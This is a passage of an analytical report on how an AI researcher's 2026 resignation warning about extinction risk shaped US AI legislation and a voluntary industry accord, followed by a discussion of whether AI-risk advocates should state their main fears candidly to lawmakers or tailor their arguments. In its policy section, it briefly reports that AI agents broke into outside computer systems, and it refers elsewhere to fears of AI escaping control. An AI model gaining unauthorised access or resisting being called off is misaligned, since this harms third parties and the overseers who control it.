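Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had 104 million views by the next day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above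 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had already written to require a "kill switch".

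The September 29 accord was much milder. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to independent audits and to safeguards against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, while Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

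The three bills pending in December go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

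### Judging what caused the change

Nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 if Coxon hadn't resigned, but each possible cause should have left different evidence in when events happened, how proposals were worded and who changed position.

If years of briefings mattered, lawmakers should have had proposals ready, and those who had attended briefings should have responded sooner or in more detail than others. Lawmakers did have proposals ready. Lieu's bill, the House audit proposal and the Thune-Klobuchar bill all existed or were under way before Coxon's post, and the ban Sanders wanted resembles what campaigners have sought since 2025. It is difficult to check whether those who attended briefings responded differently, because no group has published a full list of the offices it briefed. Briefings went on for years, so they can't explain why so many members spoke in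 the same week. But the people giving them may have acted like Kingdon's specialists, who have a proposal ready when an issue gets attention.

If testimony from insiders drove the response in Congress, lawmakers should have reacted suddenly after September 8 and cited the insiders. The timing fits this very well. But Hinton and several former OpenAI researchers had given similar warnings after leaving their companies, and Congress responded less. It may have responded more this time because Coxon's colleagues agreed with him publicly while still employed at Anthropic, or because of the events of the preceding months.

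Some accounts give Coxon too much credit. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says that his letter brought three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate together on the same legislation. But Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) shows that Thune and Klobuchar's bipartisan bill was in progress by July. California's law on auditors came a day after the resignation, but the legislature had to pass its bills for the year by the end of August. Many of those who spoke up, including Lieu and Sanders, had wanted regulation for years. Cruz, by contrast, had tried to block state AI laws in 2025 and now talked of legislation on catastrophic risks, but even he was referring to work that others in his party had begun.

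Before Coxon resigned, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. If those incidents influenced policy, we would expect proposals about containment and hacking. The accord specifically addresses unintended access, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable if their models take unintended actions against third parties. A warning about extinction would not naturally lead to either provision, and liability would be no remedy for extinction. The wording is therefore good evidence that the incidents influenced both texts, although some of the earlier bills may predate them.

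Public anger over jobs and data centres may have made politicians more willing to confront AI companies without determining what the politicians asked for. That anger would be expected to lead to measures on layoffs, electricity bills and construction, but the main provisions of the three federal bills concern the safety of models. The accord supported building more data centres, whereas voters opposed them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, as Political Wire reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson did schedule a bill on data centres for the week after Coxon's post, but he showed no sign of planning a wider one on AI. At the signing of the accord, Trump promised that technology companies would benefit the communities around their data centres.

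The midterms probably affected the timing and tone of lawmakers' statements about AI more than the content. Some of the September statements were plainly partisan. Representative Joe Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing, and many Democrats promised action in 2027, once they had a majority. But proposals kept coming in December, when candidates from close races should have lost interest if the election were the main cause. The winning party also has its own reasons to announce plans for the new Congress, however.

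To narrow this down, researchers could compare members who were retiring in 2026 with those in close races, who had more to gain from speaking. They could also look at the British and Canadian parliaments, whose members read the same post without midterm elections approaching. A jump in speeches there in the same week would make it more likely that the testimony itself mattered.

On present evidence, the insiders probably set off the statements of early September, drawing on proposals that others had prepared. The accord is weak evidence that anyone had persuaded Trump of the danger of extinction. He had dismissed that danger 19 days earlier, and the terms he signed left companies to check themselves while they expanded. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,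 Safety Promises*. A wish to reassure the public would explain the accord even if none of the participants had changed their minds about extinction.

### Those who stayed unmoved

Some of the people with the most power over AI policy did not move towards Coxon's view. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings. He was more worried that the United States would lose the AI race, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026). For someone with that fear, evidence that AI is extremely powerful is also a reason to build it first. To persuade him, advocates would need to explain why winning the race would not protect the winner, or how rivals could verify a joint slowdown. Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as another round of panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI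 extinction risk* (2026).

A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that extreme predictions usually damaged a visitor's credibility. The Democrat still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their own staff from studying the subject. So a vote for the committee wouldn't show that a member believes the warnings. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who co-wrote the kill-switch bill with Lieu, called for prudence and said that "we need AI to flourish". He seems to have supported precautions without accepting the urgency.

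Sceptics also say the warnings are marketing, because a company that says its product could end the world implies that the product is powerful. Anthropic had an obvious interest in seeming powerful in September 2026, when it was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. García Martínez hears this objection from parliamentarians and considers it fair. She replies that independent scientists give the same warnings, and that some employees have given up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

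The charge that these warnings are marketing can be tested much like the other explanations. If it were true, we would expect the warnings to praise the company's caution, come from people who stand to profit and avoid inviting strict regulation. Coxon accused his employer of irresponsibility and gave up his equity, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months and it isn't clear how much that cost him. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less, but telling investors that the company has no plan for its greatest danger is unlikely to help sell shares. The charge is more plausible for chief executives, who can warn of extinction in general terms while continuing to build the technology. Whatever the speaker's motive, lawmakers still have to decide whether the argument is sound.

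## Candour and tailoring in AI risk advocacy

An advocate who fears that AI will cause human extinction has to decide what to tell a legislator who has never thought about it. He can give the reasons that convinced him, which take time to explain and may sound like science fiction, or the reasons most likely to convince her, which might concern terrorism, children or jobs. Campaigners on AI risk have argued about this choice for years, mostly on internet forums, and some accuse others of lying.

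### Four ways to adapt an argument

"Tailoring" can mean at least four things, and they are not equally honest.

The mildest form of tailoring is translating an argument into familiar terms. An advocate might explain instrumental convergence to a former army officer by saying that almost any mission is easier to complete if nobody can call it off. If the officer concludes that AI has a software bug that a patch would fix, an honest advocate corrects her, even if the mistake makes her more sympathetic to the cause.

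An advocate can also choose which of her reasons to emphasize. Suppose she fears both that AI will escape human control and that it will help terrorists make a pathogen, and she thinks either danger would justify mandatory testing. She can talk about pathogens with a legislator on a health committee, mention that she has a larger worry, and explain it if asked.

A third practice is leading with a lesser concern while hiding the main one. A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) thought many people in AI policy did something like this, promoting regulation as a defence against bioweapons when they were more afraid of AI taking over. The commenter thought they did also consider bioweapons a real danger.

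Finally, an advocate can give reasons he does not believe. A campaigner who wants to slow AI down might tell residents that a planned data centre will poison their water, even though he has read the plans and thinks it won't.

The table applies the tests of sincerity, disclosure and openness to correction from the discussion of being reasoned with.

| Practice | Does the advocate believe the reason? | Does the listener know what the advocate is after? | Can an objection reach the advocate's main reasons? |
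|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | Yes, if the familiar version means the same | Yes | Yes |
| Selecting openly | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the listener asks about them |
| Hiding the main concern | Yes | No | No |
| Offering reasons not held | No | No | No |

The difference between selecting and hiding becomes clear when the listener has a good reply. Suppose the legislator says that screening orders for synthetic DNA would stop bioweapons more cheaply than testing AI models. An advocate who has been open about her other worry can agree and say that it remains. If she has hidden it, she must either stop arguing for the law or look for faults in DNA screening that she doesn't care about.

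Outsiders often can't tell which practice they are seeing. At a Senate hearing, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND answered a question about "apocalyptic" risks from AI partly by saying that he didn't know. Some commenters on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* thought this misrepresented his beliefs, though they were guessing at what he privately believed. Others replied that the senator had ended by asking how soon such risks might arrive, and that Matheny might honestly not have known.

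### The case for candour

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture wrote that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads people to believe false things. They criticised people who privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building more powerful models as long as they meet certain safety conditions. In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour extended the word "lie" to anything a speaker communicates that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks.

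One critic objected that few people use the word that way, and that nobody is dishonest merely for advocating a second-best policy. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide that she prefers $20. This seems right, and even the most outspoken groups do the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. In the meantime, it asks them to prepare an "off-switch", the rules and controls they would need to halt development later.

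Alfour's definition also gives advocates a reason to adapt their wording to their audience. If the phrase "extinction risk" makes a legislator picture robots with guns, an advocate who says nothing more leaves her with a false belief.

Leahy and Alfour also argued that silence harms other advocates. They wrote that because so many people who agreed with them had publicly endorsed something milder, they were often told they were a minority. Suppose, for example, that ten researchers privately want AI development to stop. The first will say so alone, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher waits for two others instead of one, only the first ever speaks, and outsiders conclude that almost nobody wants AI development to stop.

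This argument assumes that the silent researchers hold the belief, which several commenters disputed. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom the post accused of silence, replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, though he thought this would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter thought that well-designed scaling policies could cut the risk to below 5 percent if a regulator required them. Someone who believes that conceals nothing by endorsing such policies. A colleague of Christiano's complained that an accusation of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible, because it invites people to treat everything the accused says as a tactic. A speaker can therefore be candid about her own beliefs and still not be open to correction.

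MIRI's 2024 communications strategy also argues that candour is effective. MIRI expects ordinary political bargaining to reduce any bill to a useless compromise unless legislators come to share its view that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, including their children. It also thinks that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that many other groups already take the diplomatic approach. It accepts that, in the short term, officials may take it less seriously or stop inviting it.

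This argument is stronger for MIRI's aim of a shutdown than for smaller aims. A legislator can vote to make companies report serious incidents without believing that AI might kill everyone. But she would be unlikely to vote to shut down a huge industry because of deepfakes, so advocates of a shutdown have little choice but to explain the danger that would justify it.

### What Soares's evidence supports

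In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's leader, Nate Soares, offered evidence that candour works. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe everyone out, and that this could begin within three years.

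Soares also described how people responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it was published. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that this evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly.

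One critic replied that the dinner was evidence about which claims are well received, not about how to say them. Soares answered that the guests had chosen the milder claim because they wrongly expected it to be more acceptable. He has a point, since the guests nearly missed an ally because they misjudged what the official was willing to hear. But the official was already worried, so the story doesn't show how a sceptical official would have reacted.

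The praise for the book is better evidence, because some readers had been sceptical. Still, endorsing a book is less politically risky than voting for its proposals. The members of Congress who praised it only in private may have understood this, and their public silence is some evidence that candour carries political risk.

Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because even the milder bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the bill had been too mild to make sense, because supporters who really expected everyone to die would have asked for much more than annual safety reports. He noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary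 industry or a favour to its largest companies.

Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. He also understates the bill, which required much more than reports. A critic asked which opponents a stronger bill would have won over, since AI companies and investors would have fought it harder. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his version to have less chance of passing but to be better for public discussion. He and the critic therefore disagreed partly about the bill's purpose.

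Candour also makes it easier for listeners to disagree, which is an advantage whether or not it persuades them. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* contrasted plain statements of belief with phrases such as "we can all agree", which pressure the listener. Someone who hears "I think this could kill everyone, and here is why" knows exactly what she is free to reject.

### The case for tailoring

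People already care about different things before campaigners meet them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and a daughter wants to leave college to work in construction. The campaigner John Sherman wants advocates to seek out people with worries like these. He says that extinction is his main concern, but that advocates have to take "side roads" to reach it. He told a reporter this openly, so he is not hiding his aim from the public, but the family would know it only if campaigners also told them.

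Tailoring can also protect access to officials. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is a dialogue between Olivia Jimenez and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong. Jimenez said that since moving to Washington she had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. Other staffers told her that the subject would be poorly received, but gave no specific evidence. The senior House Democrat who said in 2026 that extreme predictions usually hurt a visitor's credibility is a more direct source, but still gave only one person's impression.

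Jimenez also said that getting from extinction to a particular clause in a bill takes many steps of reasoning, so she was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then argue from whatever was true and closest to the proposal. Choosing arguments this way can be honest, but she worried that officials might underestimate her concern even if she had told them about it, because someone who talks calmly about balancing innovation and safety doesn't sound as if she thinks everyone might die.

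The third reason for tailoring is that small movements need allies. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety campaigners will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with other groups. Parents, workers and people who fear extinction can support the same law for different reasons. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that such a coalition would drop its concern about extinction and fight for popular measures, such as a halt to data centres, that may not be good policy. Advocates who hide their fear of extinction make this more likely, because allies who haven't been told what a clause is for can't know that the advocates would refuse to trade it away.

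Campaigners in coalitions are also tempted to use their allies' authority to support claims that some of those allies don't accept. One LessWrong commenter recommended telling television viewers that a list of admired people oppose building superintelligence, right next to the statement that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. He saw no need to explain that some people on the list don't accept the statement about extinction. Each sentence would be true, but many viewers would form a false belief about who fears extinction, so this fails the test of disclosure.

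Advocates can respond to different concerns and build coalitions by openly choosing which arguments to make and putting them in terms that suit each audience. The case for tailoring therefore doesn't support the claim, made by a commenter on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, that politics "requires some degree of deception or at least complicity with bias". Only the fear of losing access gives advocates a reason to hide what they believe, and the evidence that candour loses them access is mostly hearsay.

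Another comment, *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, describes a way to combine the two approaches. The advocate explains the danger of extinction in terms the listener can follow, says how the proposal would also help with the listener's more immediate concerns, and then listens. The commenter thinks the main mistake is believing that it's your job to convince people, and an advocate who stops trying to control the outcome has less reason to hide anything.

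### "You'll never persuade people like that"

Outspoken advocates often hear that their approach will put other people off. In *You'll Never Persuade People Like That* (2023), Zack M. Davis asks why anyone would respond to an argument by predicting how it will affect someone outside the conversation.

Davis explains appeals to absent listeners by comparing debate to bargaining. A ruler with a 60 percent chance of winning a territory by war can do equally well on average, and save lives and money, by accepting 60 percent of it in a treaty. Both sides usually prefer some treaty to fighting, but they have to agree on one, so each looks for ways to get better terms. One tactic, which Davis takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, is to move the decision to someone absent. If a buyer says that her hard-to-reach boss has to approve any purchase over $500, an impatient seller may give her a discount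 on a $600 item. Davis thinks that a person who is starting to be convinced against her will does something similar when she claims that the speaker needs to convince somebody else, and he advises the speaker to press harder.

Many readers said that this wasn't what they meant by the phrase. One had used it with his father-in-law, who was writing a book about Jewish religious courts and husbands who refuse to grant a divorce. The book argued that rabbis could find grounds to dissolve such marriages if they wanted to. The son-in-law agreed with this himself, but he had grown up among ultra-Orthodox Jews and knew that the judges would dismiss the author as naive or heretical. He advised his father-in-law to drop that argument and concentrate on the legal details.

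Someone who is bargaining will usually reject the conclusion, raise the complaint when the argument gets strong, and be vague about who would be put off, whereas someone giving advice will often share the aim, name the audience and suggest an alternative. The people who told MIRI to be more diplomatic look more like advisers, and MIRI thought they meant well.

Legislators' motives are harder to judge. A legislator who says that her voters would never accept a pause in AI development does have to answer to them, but she may also be citing them to avoid saying that she disagrees. The advocate can ask, "If your voters supported it, would you?" If she says no, the advocate can ask for her own objection and respond to it.

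Sincere advice can still be wrong, since even political professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour recalls experts warning that talking to politicians about extinction would not work. He says ControlAI proved them wrong when 112 British lawmakers backed its campaign. The signatures show that plain talk about extinction didn't prevent some lawmakers from giving their support, but not that it worked better than a milder approach would have. A critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the signers, about as many as the 33 who had signed another motion on AI.

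### Concealment and later trust

In the dialogue with Jimenez, Habryka worried mainly about what happens when people discover that advocates have hidden their motives or connections. He had often heard that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, recruited one another into policy jobs in Washington while asking everyone to keep their ties quiet. He feared that once the public noticed, it would become suspicious of everyone involved, because nobody could tell who belonged to the group. Jimenez said that a few people in AI policy had asked her to play down their friendship, so she would seem disloyal if she answered honestly.

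The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 made Habryka less tolerant of such secrecy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who had lobbied for rules that would have favoured his company. Habryka said he couldn't distinguish Bankman-Fried's methods from those of other effective altruists in politics, though he noticed some difference.

A group can find concealment worthwhile even if it harms the movement as a whole. Suppose a candid group gets a fair hearing in 50 of 100 offices and a group that hides its main concern gets one in 70, but exposure cuts that to 20. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the second group can expect a hearing in

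0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 offices,

which is better than candour. Now suppose that ten groups do this and that officials stop trusting all of them if any one is exposed. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Each group can then expect a hearing in about 37 offices, fewer than if they had all been candid. The numbers are invented, but they show why an advocate who considers only her own risk may conceal too much.

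Neither speaker thought everything should be public. Habryka defended secrecy for dissidents under authoritarian governments and for gay people in hostile societies. Jimenez noted that journalists may distort what they learn. Her tentative rule was to answer honestly if asked about one's connections and never to ask others to play them down, but not to feel obliged to bring them up.

By the time of the dialogue, Politico had published articles about the movement's influence in Washington, but Jimenez thought they had so far interfered very little with people's work. If so, advocates had gained little by keeping quiet, but the loss of trust that Habryka feared had not happened either, though he warned that such damage could build up unseen and then appear suddenly.

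A campaign can be blunt about AI risk without being open about who runs it. In October 2023 ControlAI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing clips of Christiano and of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussing the danger. At first the campaign did not disclose on its website who ran it. It later named its director, Andrea Miotti, and said he also worked at Conjecture. One commenter defended anonymous political speech because people may need protection from unfair retaliation. But a legislator weighing a campaign's criticism of AI companies has good reason to ask whether another AI company's staff are behind it.

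### How to find out whether candour costs influence

No published experiment appears to have tested whether lawmakers respond worse to advocates who state their main fear. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) says that many organisations censor themselves, so they are guessing how lawmakers would react to candour. The experiments that tested extinction headlines on the public don't answer this question, because they did not compare advocates who disclosed their main concern with advocates who hid it.

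A direct test would randomly assign legislators to different briefings on the same bill. One version would begin with extinction. Another would begin with bioweapons and say that the speaker's main fear is extinction. A third would cover only bioweapons, and to keep it honest, the organisers could use speakers whose main fear is bioweapons. The speakers for all three versions would have to be equally skilled, or differences in skill could distort the result.

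The test would need many legislators. If half of the offices would normally agree to a second meeting, reliably detecting a fall to 40 percent takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

offices for each version. The US Congress has only 535 voting members, too few to compare even two versions, but American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members between them.

Tracking second meetings would show whether candour reduces access to legislators. To learn whether it reduces influence, researchers would also have to record what legislators did over the following year and what they thought the bill was for. Otherwise, Soares and his friend might disagree about the result as they did about SB 1047, with one judging by votes and the other by whether discussion improved.

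The effect on trust would be easier to study. Researchers could show survey participants an advocate's case for AI regulation based on the risk of bioweapons, then tell a random half that her main fear was AI takeover and that she had chosen not to mention it. If that half trusted her next argument much less than the other half did, that would support Habryka's worry. A third group could hear about this fear from the advocate at the start, which would show whether people object to the belief or to the concealment.
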